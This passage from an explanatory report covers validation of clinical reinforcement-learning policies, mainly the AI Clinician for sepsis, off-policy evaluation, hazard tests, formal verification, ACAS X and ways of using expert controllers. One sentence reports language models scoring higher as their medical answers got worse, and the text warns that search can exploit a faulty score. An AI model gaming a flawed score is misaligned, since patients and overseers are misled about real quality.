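Experts can approve a policy that fails or doubt one that works, so their review can't replace validation. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for acute kidney injury that did well on past records but worsened outcomes in real use. Conversely, the clinicians in the ventilator study seem to have been too pessimistic about children who had spent weeks on a ventilator.

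### What the AI Clinician learned

The AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, shows how hard validation can be. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), using the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. A program divided up to 72 hours of each stay into 4-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states, each a group of similar patients. In each state, the policy chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible actions. The reward depended only on whether the patient survived, and a policy's value could range from −100 to +100.

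The program used the records to estimate how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each treatment. It then calculated which treatment had the highest expected reward. The researchers built 500 versions and chose the one with the best cautious estimate (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval) on patients they had held back. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

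The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals received a vasopressor 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions.

Komorowski and colleagues also found that patients died least often when their doses matched the policy's recommendations. This does not establish that following the policy saves lives, because the same pattern can arise if doses match more often for patients who are less ill. Suppose the dose has no effect on survival. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are mildly ill and 5% of them die, while 200 are severely ill and 30% of them die. Mildly ill patients mostly need no vasopressor, so doctors' doses match the policy's for 90% of them. Doctors treat severely ill patients in many different ways, and their doses match for only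 20%. The death rate is then 6% among patients whose doses matched and 22% among the rest.

### Estimating a policy's results from other people's decisions

The value of 84.5 came from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would have done. The usual method is importance sampling. It gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. The weight of patient i is

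wᵢ = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / b(a_T | s_T)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action a in state s, b(a | s) is the probability that the doctors would choose it, and T is the number of steps. If Gᵢ is the patient's total reward, the weighted estimate of the new policy's value is

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose the new policy recommends one action in each state, and doctors took that action 30% of the time at each of five independent steps. The ratio at each step is 1/0.3 if the doctor took the recommended action and 0 otherwise. A patient therefore counts only if all five actions match, which has a probability of 0.3⁵ = 0.00243. Of 10,000 patients, about 24 would count, each with a weight of (1/0.3)⁵, or about 412.

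If 3 of the 24 patients died, the estimated death rate under the new policy is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 32%. Because the estimate uses only 24 of the 10,000 patients in the database, one more death among them would raise it to 16.7%.

The simplest version of importance sampling divides by the number of patients, and it can produce survival rates above 100%. If 30 patients matched and 27 of them survived, it would estimate the survival rate at 27 × 412 / 10,000, or 111%. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights instead, which gives 27/30, or 90%. It has a small bias, but its estimate can't exceed 100%.

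Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, report the *effective sample size* alongside their estimates:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example the effective sample size is 24, because 24 patients have equal weights and the rest have none. To avoid so many zero weights, Sun and Tang evaluate a softened policy, which follows the recommendation 90% of the time and the doctors' habits otherwise. A matching step then has a ratio of 3.1 and a mismatch has a ratio of 0.1, so patients with one or two mismatches still count a little. In the example this roughly doubles the effective sample size, to 50, but the estimate is for a slightly different policy from the one a hospital would use.

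Long stays make the problem worse. The AI Clinician's 72-hour records have 18 steps. Even if doctors agreed with a policy 80% of the time at each step, under 2% of patients would have treatment that matched the policy at all 18.

Data from more patients would reduce this kind of error, but it wouldn't help if the doctors' probabilities are wrong. The formula assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* points out that hospitals can't electronically record the fluid a patient loses through breath and skin, while a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is waterlogged. If doctors withhold fluid for reasons like this, the program treats patients with similar records as comparable even though their conditions differed.

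### What the critics objected to

Jeter (2019) soon challenged the work in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Sun and Tang report one objection, that 4-hour blocks may be too coarse to capture rapid changes in a patient's condition. Blood pressure can collapse and recover within one block, and the average would hide both events. The AI Clinician's developers published further details of their approach, also in 2019, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

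The reward can also be flawed. The AI Clinician's first author has since argued, in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), that sepsis records count every death as a failure, although for some frail patients sepsis is the natural end of life. This biases models toward more aggressive treatment. When doctors and family choose comfort over further treatment, the records show little treatment followed by death, and a model may learn from them that more treatment would have helped.

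### Six stages of evidence

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, sets out what a developer should establish before and after a policy reaches patients:

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match the real clinical decision? | Review of the states, actions and reward by clinicians and others affected |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for rare treatments, missing data and hidden reasons for treatment |
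| Estimation | Would the policy improve average outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with their uncertainty |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests on subgroups, under other assumptions and in worse conditions |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in everyday work? | Silent running, then a controlled introduction or trial |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, repeated audits and a response when conditions change |

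The order matters because a later stage can't make up for a failure at an earlier one. If the records leave out the doctors' reasons, three off-policy methods may agree closely and all be wrong, since they all assume that nothing important is missing. Zhao therefore treats agreement between methods as a useful check but not proof.

Experts contribute most directly to formulating the problem. They can point out that an "action" in the records is only an order for a drug, and that a nurse may have given the drug an hour later or not at all. They can also say which outcomes matter and which safety rules nobody may break. In stress testing, they can suggest realistic changes, such as a staff shortage or a new treatment guideline.

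Few projects reach the fifth stage. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned policies from existing data. Three tested their policies prospectively on people, two used a simulator, and 45 used only past records.

### Clinicians define the hazards

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the AI Clinician's developers worked with safety engineers to test it for specific dangers. They used clinicians' opinions and published research to define four hazards:

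- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the highest dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid in the circulation
- giving the highest dose of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who has already accumulated more than 10 litres.

This kind of test doesn't require anyone to know the best dose. Experts who disagree about whether a patient should get 250 or 500 ml may still agree that a litre would be dangerous.

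The doctors in the records made one of these four hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 for each hazardous decision, a value they found by trial and error, and the number fell to 18,929, which is 12% below the doctors' total.

The improvement is real but small. A mask or shield could have removed all 18,929, because a less hazardous dose was available in every case. The AI Clinician's states may also have limited the penalty's effect. Each state groups similar patients, and the policy has to recommend the same treatment for all of them, even if some have a blood pressure just below the hazard threshold and others just above it. A shield that checks each patient's blood pressure wouldn't have this problem.

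Another weakness of this test is that its hazard definitions may count some good decisions as unsafe. When blood pressure was below the study's threshold, the doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid 54% of the time. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill in other respects, so the doctors may have decided to tolerate the low pressure. A policy that makes fewer decisions labelled unsafe therefore isn't necessarily safer.

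### A simulated trial of time steps

Frost and colleagues tested the objection about coarse time steps using insulin instead of fluids, beginning with real intensive-care patients on insulin drips. Suppose a nurse measures high blood glucose at 9:10 and raises the insulin at 9:20. With 4-hour blocks that start at 8:00, a common method takes the patient's state from the previous block, which ended before the high reading. The reading then appears to be a result of the extra insulin, when it was actually the reason the nurse gave more. This reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs of readings and adjustments that fell in the same block. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

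Real records can't show how much harm comes from converting them to fixed time steps, because nobody knows what would have happened under the learned policy. The researchers therefore tested this on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in place of some animal studies. A trained program acted as the clinician and made decisions at irregular times. The researchers applied three learning methods to the program's original records and to versions converted to steps of 10 minutes, 2 hours or 4 hours. They then used each resulting policy to treat the virtual patients.

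Two of the three methods search for better treatments, and the third only imitates. With the original records, both search methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With 4-hour steps, every policy did worse than the clinician, and performance fell by as much as 60% compared with policies learned from the original records.

Off-policy evaluation did not reveal the problem. On the records with 2-hour and 4-hour steps, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The policies were trained and evaluated on the same distorted records, much as the pandemic experiment used one surrogate model for both training and evaluation. On the original records, the predictions were fairly accurate.

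The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis. The simulated clinician's decision times were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, and the simulator has far fewer measurements than an intensive-care record. Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on real sepsis records. Policies with 1-hour and 2-hour steps did best overall with one training method, but the pattern changed with another. They also had to judge the policies by importance sampling, which gets less reliable as steps get shorter because the policy must match the doctors' choices on more decisions per patient.

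*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator in which a policy can choose when to act as well as what to do. But its sepsis version learned from the same Boston database as the AI Clinician, so the doctors' unrecorded reasons for their decisions could distort it too.

### Proving things about a model of the patient

*Formal verification* calculates the exact probability of an outcome over all the courses an illness could take in a mathematical model, whereas a simulated trial samples only some of them. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) illustrates this with a tiny model. One treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7, and 80% of patients in the intermediate state survive, so the chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The alternative treatment leads to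 the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death, so the chance of survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. This proves that no policy in the model can give a patient more than an 86% chance of survival.

Gross applied the same reasoning to ICU-Sepsis, a public model with 716 patient states and the AI Clinician's 25 treatments. Its builders estimated the probabilities from about 17,000 patients, following the AI Clinician's data processing. Survival in this model ranges from 63.3% under the worst possible policy to 87.5% under the best. Under every policy, there is at least a 53% chance of a period of low blood pressure.

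These limits give a rough check on other estimates. In their 2022 study, Festor and colleagues put the value of the original AI Clinician at 99.5. If they used the 2018 scale, on which 100 means that everyone survives and −100 that everyone dies, that means a survival rate above 99%. The patients and methods weren't identical, but a figure so far above 87.5% is hard to believe as a forecast of survival.

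Gross also trained a neural network and verified that it reached the 87.5% maximum. This isn't surprising, since the network began by copying the best policy, and during further training a shield replaced any inferior choice with one of the best ones. But in 93% of states, the input with the most influence on the network's decision was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose while making little use of data on the patient's organs. This doesn't reduce survival in the model, but in a hospital where doctors have different habits, the last dose could be a poor guide. The survival rate alone would not have revealed this possible problem.

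These proofs all concern the model, whose probabilities come from treatment in Boston between 2001 and 2012. If the doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing treatments distorted those probabilities, the limits are wrong for real patients even though the calculation is exact. The ICU-Sepsis paper says that nobody should use its model to guide medical practice.

### From silent running to the ward

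These tests are usually followed by *shadow mode*, in which the software makes recommendations for current patients that their doctors don't see. This shows whether the software works on live data and how often its recommendations differ from the staff's decisions, without putting patients at risk. Shadow mode can't show whether patients would do better with the recommendations, because nobody follows them.

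The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a shadow-mode study of the AI Clinician in two groups of British hospitals. The study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. According to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the team presented batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care clinicians. The XP2 study was to put the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with a total of 64 doctors and patients, to prepare for a large randomised trial.

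XP2 was due to finish in June 2023. Imperial College London last updated the study's registry entry in February 2023, before anyone had enrolled, and the registry now lists its status as "unknown". XP1 has the same status. Neither entry shows a randomised trial under way, so eight years after the original paper there is still no good evidence that the AI Clinician helps or harms patients. This lack of evidence isn't unusual. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, found that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment still comes from past records.

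A bedside study would test the combined decisions of doctors and software rather than the policy assessed in off-policy evaluation, because doctors accept some recommendations, change others and ignore the rest. Zhao recommends recording how the software presents its advice, how quickly doctors respond and when they override it. Without these records, researchers couldn't tell whether a trial disappointed because the policy was bad or because doctors rarely followed it.

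Software that warns of sepsis has been through more testing, with mixed results. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospitals had widely adopted one such system, the Epic Sepsis Model, before an independent study found that it caught only 33% of cases and that 12% of its alarms were correct. A study of another system, TREWS, covered more than 590,000 patient visits and found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours than when they didn't. But the study didn't assign the quick responses at random. Clinicians may have been slower with patients whose sepsis was harder to recognise or treat, so the alerts may not explain all of the difference.

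Testing has to continue after launch because the policy's treatments change the states patients will be in when it is next used. If it prescribes vasopressors almost twice as often, more patients will enter states that were rare in the records, where its estimates are least reliable. Zhao suggests monitoring the mix of treatments, outcomes in each subgroup, the rate of overrides and data quality, and withdrawing or retesting the policy if these change substantially. The radiotherapy example showed that monitoring accuracy alone isn't enough.

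### Simulated encounters between aircraft

Aviation has taken a computer-optimised policy through the whole sequence. For decades, airliners have carried TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It follows rules that engineers wrote and repeatedly revised. ACAS X, a replacement that MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses an optimised table instead. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the approach.

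The state includes the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, and the time until they would be close horizontally. The possible actions are to issue an advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", or to give no alert. A near-collision has a large penalty, and alerts and changes of instruction have smaller ones. A program works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet, calculates the expected penalty for each action in each state, and stores the results in a table for the aircraft's computer to look up.

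Experts shaped the policy mainly through the penalties used to optimise it. A policy that minimised only collisions would alert constantly, and pilots would stop trusting it, so the designers also had to consider what pilots and air traffic controllers could accept. They simulated encounters, and reviewers looked for and found unnecessary or confusing advisories. The designers then adjusted the design and ran the simulations again to check whether a correction had made something else worse.

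Near-collisions are too rare to supply enough test cases, so the laboratory built a statistical model of encounters from radar recordings and used it to simulate very large numbers of encounters. The main measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If a million simulated encounters produce 2,000 near-collisions without the system and 200 with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. If 50 of those 200 happened only because a pilot followed an advisory, the designers can examine those 50 individually.

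Medicine has no equivalent of this comparison. A simulator can run the same encounter with and without an advisory, and engineers understand aircraft motion well enough to trust both results. A patient receives only one treatment, so researchers have to estimate the outcome of the other.

People are harder to simulate than aircraft. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had received a TCAS instruction to climb but followed a controller's instruction to descend. A test that assumes every pilot obeys TCAS would miss this danger, so simulations also need pilots who respond late or do the opposite.

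Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, used formal verification to prove which advisories are safe in which positions, under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They found further problems when they compared these results with a version of ACAS X under development, whose advisories conflicted with the proof in some cases. The system also went through flight tests, and an industry standard followed in 2018.

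### What regulators require

In the United States, the first legal question is whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and is not binding. Software has to meet four conditions to be exempt:

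- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that meets all four criteria doesn't have to follow the FDA's rules for devices before or after it goes on sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

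In January 2026 the FDA said it would generally not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency doesn't define this term. A policy that recommends one dose of fluid for sepsis would probably have trouble qualifying, because experts disagree about the right dose. Software for urgent decisions may also fail the condition on independent review, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), presumably because a doctor in a hurry can't check the reasoning.

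That condition concerns what the software is intended to let a clinician do. It doesn't require evidence that clinicians catch mistakes, and explanations did little to help them do so in the experiments on wrong advice.

The requirements for AI that counts as a device are still developing. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026) reported in October that the agency aimed to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

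The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about human oversight. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2027 date is for uses that the Act itself lists, including dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients. The 2028 date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

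Neither the American conditions nor the European duties specify what share of bad recommendations a human overseer must catch. Before launch, a manufacturer could measure what share clinicians catch by giving them some deliberately unsafe recommendations, as in the simulated intensive-care ward.

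## When expert knowledge helps learning and when it hinders

Validation shows whether a finished policy works, but a builder has to decide much earlier how much expert knowledge to put into it. The evidence so far is mixed. Experts' rules let a StarCraft learner win games it never won without them, but seeds with a few mistakes gave no advantage in lunar lander. There is also a well-known argument that builders do better in the long run to leave expert knowledge out.

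### The bitter lesson

Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers often build their own knowledge into programs, which helps in the short term. In the long run, the programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge may even hold them back. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which relies on search and learning and improves as computers do.

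Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton argues that expert knowledge hinders learning for two reasons. Encoding it takes time that researchers could spend on general methods, and it tends to complicate programs in ways that make them worse at using extra computation. He accepts that the two approaches need not conflict, but thinks they usually do in practice. His argument also assumes that computation keeps getting much cheaper. If it didn't, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways left to improve a program.

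The clearest example is the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a program that was given only the rules and started by playing at random. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, first learned from human experts' games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

In each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores how the game might continue and usually finds better moves than the network suggested. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games, which makes the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

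That score makes human knowledge look more harmful than it was, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. A fairer test used a network of the same design that learned only to predict human experts' moves. It played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. However, this tested imitation rather than seeding, because the human-trained network never went on to learn from its own games.

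The best evidence on seeding comes from AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games and used hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. Human input had apparently become a handicap, though the match doesn't show whether the human games or the features caused this.

Human teaching would still have saved some time. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners, but the delay mattered little because it could play millions of games.

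### What Go has and a hospital lacks

More computation helps a learner only if the learner can use it to generate experience. AlphaGo Zero could do this because the rules of Go amount to a perfect simulator. It played about 19 games a second, so in 17 minutes it could play as many games as there were patient stays (18,923) in the sepsis study that combined clinical limits with a guard. More computation doesn't give a hospital more patients, and although a simulator can supply artificial ones, somebody has to build it from the same records, with the same gaps.

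*The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), whose title stands for "feedback information loop", treats the delay before feedback as the central issue. It points out that AlphaGo Zero and other celebrated systems learned from millions of attempts, with feedback on each in under a second. A million checks, one after another, take 12 days at a second each and 114 years at an hour each. The paper's examples of slow feedback are chemistry and code for graphics processors, but feedback is also slow in intensive care, where the outcome of a stay takes days.

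Running checks in parallel helps. If k checks can run at once, each takes time τ and the total time available is B, the number of checks is

M = kB/τ

A group of hospitals with 100 intensive-care beds and an average stay of 10 days gets 100 × 365/10 = 3,650 patient outcomes a year, whereas AlphaGo Zero completed that many games of self-play in a little over three minutes.

When the number of checks is limited, choosing better candidates raises the chance of finding a good one. If a randomly chosen candidate is good enough with probability p, the chance of finding at least one good candidate in M independent checks is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. With p = 1/10,000 and 1,000 checks, that is about 10%. If an expert can rule out nine-tenths of the candidates, all of them bad, p rises to 1/1,000 and the chance of success to 63%. But if the expert's rule also excludes every good candidate, the chance falls to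 zero. Rozanov and colleagues avoid this problem by making each expert stage a condition that any good solution must meet. For example, a program has to run before it can run fast. Few clinical rules can be relied on to keep every good candidate.

In one experiment, language models wrote code for graphics processors in stages, as a human programmer would. This approach outperformed the existing methods it was compared with. Checking the code took minutes, so the result only modestly supports a claim about treatments whose effects take weeks to appear.

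Go also has a clear score, since the aim is to win and a program that wins more games is better. A hospital has to define its own score and can get it wrong, as the earlier examples show. In sepsis records, every death counts as a failure, even when the patient and family had chosen comfort care, and language models scored higher as their medical answers got worse. If the score is faulty, more search may just find more ways to exploit the fault.

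Go's other advantage is that mistakes are harmless, so it didn't matter that AlphaGo Zero's first games were terrible. A system learning the same way on a hospital ward would have to make its early mistakes on patients.

A factory falls in between. The score may be fairly clear, such as how closely a furnace keeps to the right temperature, and engineers can often simulate the equipment. But trials on the real equipment are slow and can ruin it. If a controller acts once a minute, a million steps take almost two years.

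The bitter lesson looks as strong as ever where all these premises hold. In 2026, general AI systems proved major theorems in mathematics, where a computer can check the proofs. Rozanov and colleagues list a mathematical prover among the systems that get feedback in under a second.

Sutton's argument is also about the long run, by which he means slightly longer than a typical research project. He accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short run, and a hospital has to treat this year's patients with the data it has now.

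### How wrong can an expert be?

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the value of an expert's guess depends on its accuracy and on the amount of data.

A hospital wants to estimate the rate p at which a treatment causes a complication. It has n past cases, in which the observed rate was r. An expert guesses a rate g, which is wrong by b, so g = p + b. The hospital treats the guess as if it were worth k extra cases:

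estimate = (nr + kg) / (n + k)

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It has one part from chance variation in the cases and one from the expert's mistake:

error with the guess = [np(1 − p) + k²b²] / (n + k)²

error without the guess = p(1 − p)/n

Setting the first below the second and simplifying shows that the guess helps exactly when

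b² < p(1 − p)(2/k + 1/n)

If the true rate is 0.3 and n and k are both 20, the right-hand side is 0.21 × 0.15 = 0.0315. The expert's guess then improves the estimate if it is off by less than about 0.18, which means any guess from 13% to 47%. A guess that is off by 0.1 gives an error of 0.0051, about half the 0.0105 from the data alone. A guess that is off by 0.3 gives an error of 0.0251, more than double the data-only error.

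The next table adds a "hard" version, in which the hospital simply adopts the expert's figure and ignores the data.

| Cases | Data alone | Soft guess, wrong by 0.1 | Soft guess, wrong by 0.3 | Hard guess, wrong by 0.1 | Hard guess, wrong by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.0051 | 0.0251 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 200 | 0.00105 | 0.00095 | 0.00161 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 2,000 | 0.000105 | 0.000104 | 0.000112 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |

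With 2,000 cases, neither the good nor the bad soft guess makes much difference. The error of a hard guess stays the same however many cases there are. A hard guess that is wrong by 0.1 has very slightly less error than an estimate from 20 cases, but almost ten times as much as an estimate from 200.

The influence of an expert's soft guess fades only if its weight stays fixed as the data grow. If the hospital always gave the expert as much weight as all its cases together, the estimate would stay wrong by half the expert's error, b, however many cases it collected. A penalty that makes up a fixed share of the average training error can have this effect, even though it is a soft constraint.

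In the model, the best weight for an expert's guess is k = p(1 − p)/b², where b is the error in the guess. A guess that is wrong by 0.1 should count as much as 21 cases, and one that is wrong by 0.3 as much as about two. Either guess would improve the estimate at those weights, so the harm in the example comes from giving a poor guess too much weight. But nobody knows b in advance, since anyone who did could correct the guess.

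### When the data are wrong as well

The model so far assumes that the cases are representative. Often they aren't, and then letting the data overrule the expert can be a mistake.

In the invented pneumonia example, 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, but 20% would die if treated at home. Suppose a doctor correctly guesses the 20%, and the hospital gives that guess the same weight as 20 patient records. If the hospital combines it with 20 records of patients who all got intensive care, its estimate of the death rate at home is 12.5%. With 2,000 such records, the estimate is 5.1%. Adding records makes the estimate worse because they measure the death rate under intensive care, not the death rate at home.

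The choice between soft and hard knowledge therefore depends on what is wrong with the data. If the cases are few but representative, soft knowledge is safer, because more cases will correct the expert's mistakes. If the cases don't show what would happen under another treatment, collecting more of the same kind won't help, and well-founded knowledge has to be hard enough that the data don't override it.

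### Five ways to use an expert controller

Estimating a single rate is very different from learning a policy. For policies, the most thorough recent test is *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026), which compares several ways of using an expert's advice. The expert is a controller of the kind many machines already have, which works reasonably well and which a learner can query at any moment for the action it would take. Earlier studies had tested each method on different tasks with different experts.

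Berthelot and colleagues put five of these methods on top of the same program, SAC (soft actor-critic). In SAC, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and others, the critics, estimate the future reward of each action. The methods use the expert as follows:

- IBRL compares the critics' estimates for the expert's action and the learner's own action, and takes whichever is higher.
- JSRL-curriculum lets the expert start each episode and then hand over to the learner. The handover comes earlier as training goes on.
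- JSRL-training-time lets the expert act for the first part of training, after which the learner is on its own.
- Residual SAC always starts from the expert's action and adds a correction of limited size.
- EDGE, their own method, chooses between the two actions at random, with better odds for the one that has the higher cautious estimate.

EDGE calculates a cautious estimate for each action by taking the lowest critic's rating and subtracting κ times the gap between the highest and lowest ratings. Suppose two critics rate the expert's action at 10 and 12 and the learner's at 11 and 17. With κ = 1, the cautious estimates are 10 − 2 = 8 for the expert's action and 11 − 6 = 5 for the learner's. EDGE divides the difference of 3 by a setting τ and applies the logistic function σ to get the probability of following the expert. With τ = 2, that probability is σ(1.5) = 0.82. A method that compared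 only the lowest ratings, 10 and 11, would always choose the learner's action, even though the critics disagree more about it.

The comparison used four simulated tasks: flying an aircraft in a circle without crashing, using two pumps to keep the water in connected tanks at the right levels, holding the temperatures in a glass furnace, and making a cheetah-like robot run. The experts were standard industrial feedback controllers, except in the robot task, where the expert was a fixed rhythm of movements. The researchers trained each learner 100 times (50 for the robot), with different random numbers and a million steps each time. The learners' scores are averages over the middle half of these runs.

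| | Aircraft | Robot | Tanks | Furnace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4,766 | 291 | 246 | 4,315 |
| Learning alone | −6,099 | 666.9 | 243.1 | 5,406 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 813.5 | 239.4 | 5,413 |
| JSRL-curriculum | 9,291 | 817.5 | 239.0 | 5,405 |
| JSRL-training-time | 9,651 | 773.5 | 237.2 | 5,409 |
| Residual SAC | 3,211 | 738.8 | 250.4 | 5,424 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 751.2 | 242.7 | 5,416 |
| Highest possible | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 5,760 |

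On the aircraft task, four of the methods came close to the maximum score and scored about twice as high as the expert, while the learner without an expert failed completely. As in StarCraft, a mediocre expert was enough to get learning started. The expert on the robot task was even weaker. It scored less than half as much as a learner without help, yet every method that used it ended 11 to 23% above that learner. These results give no sign that a weak expert limits a learner that is free to depart from its advice.

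On the other two tasks the expert made little difference. Four of the five guided learners ended up performing slightly worse than the unguided one on the tanks, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term" is therefore too strong.

Two statements in the paper don't match its tables. According to the text, no method that used an expert beat learning alone by more than about 1% on the tanks or the furnace. But Residual SAC scored 250.4 on the tanks, against 243.1 for learning alone, a gain of 3%. Berthelot and colleagues also write that no method beat the expert on either task, and they recommend using the expert directly. On the furnace, though, the expert scored 4,315 and every learner scored at least 5,405, about 25% more. The averaging may explain part of this gap. The expert's score is a plain mean of 16 to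 20 runs that varied widely, so a few very bad runs could have pulled it down, while the learners' scores leave out the worst quarter. Even so, the printed numbers don't support the advice to use the expert on the furnace.

### Three ways to fail

Berthelot and colleagues identify three failures, each linked to a way of using the expert.

They call the first a "critic blind spot", and it affects IBRL. Whenever the expert's action has the higher estimate, IBRL takes it and records what happened. It records nothing new about its own action in that situation, so the estimate for that action goes out of date, yet the actor improves by following those estimates. If the expert is very good, its action keeps getting the higher estimate and the blind spot persists.

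The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. On the tanks, IBRL did less than 2% worse than learning alone (one-sided p = 0.031). After IBRL did slightly better than learning alone on the furnace, the researchers narrowed their prediction to experts that reach at least 90% of what a learner can achieve. The two JSRL methods don't choose actions this way, yet they scored even lower than IBRL on the tanks, so something else must also reduce learners' performance when the expert is strong.

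The aircraft task gives better evidence that the selection rule matters. After 300,000 steps, standard EDGE scored 6,230, while a version that always took the action with the higher estimate and didn't penalize disagreement among the critics scored 2,293. Restoring either the random choice or the penalty recovered most of the difference. But by a million steps IBRL itself had slightly overtaken EDGE, so any blind spot seems to have slowed learning on this task without reducing final performance.

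The second failure affects Residual SAC, which can adjust the expert's action only by a limited amount. If the expert makes large mistakes, as on the aircraft task, the correction is too small to fix them. The same limit is an advantage when the expert is good. On the tanks, Residual SAC matched the expert from the first test, while the other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps. That would matter in a real plant, where poor performance during training costs money.

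However, the size limit can't fully explain Residual SAC's result on the aircraft task. A correction of zero would have matched the expert's score of 4,766, but Residual SAC scored 3,211. Unless the expert's average was high by chance, learning made the controller worse.

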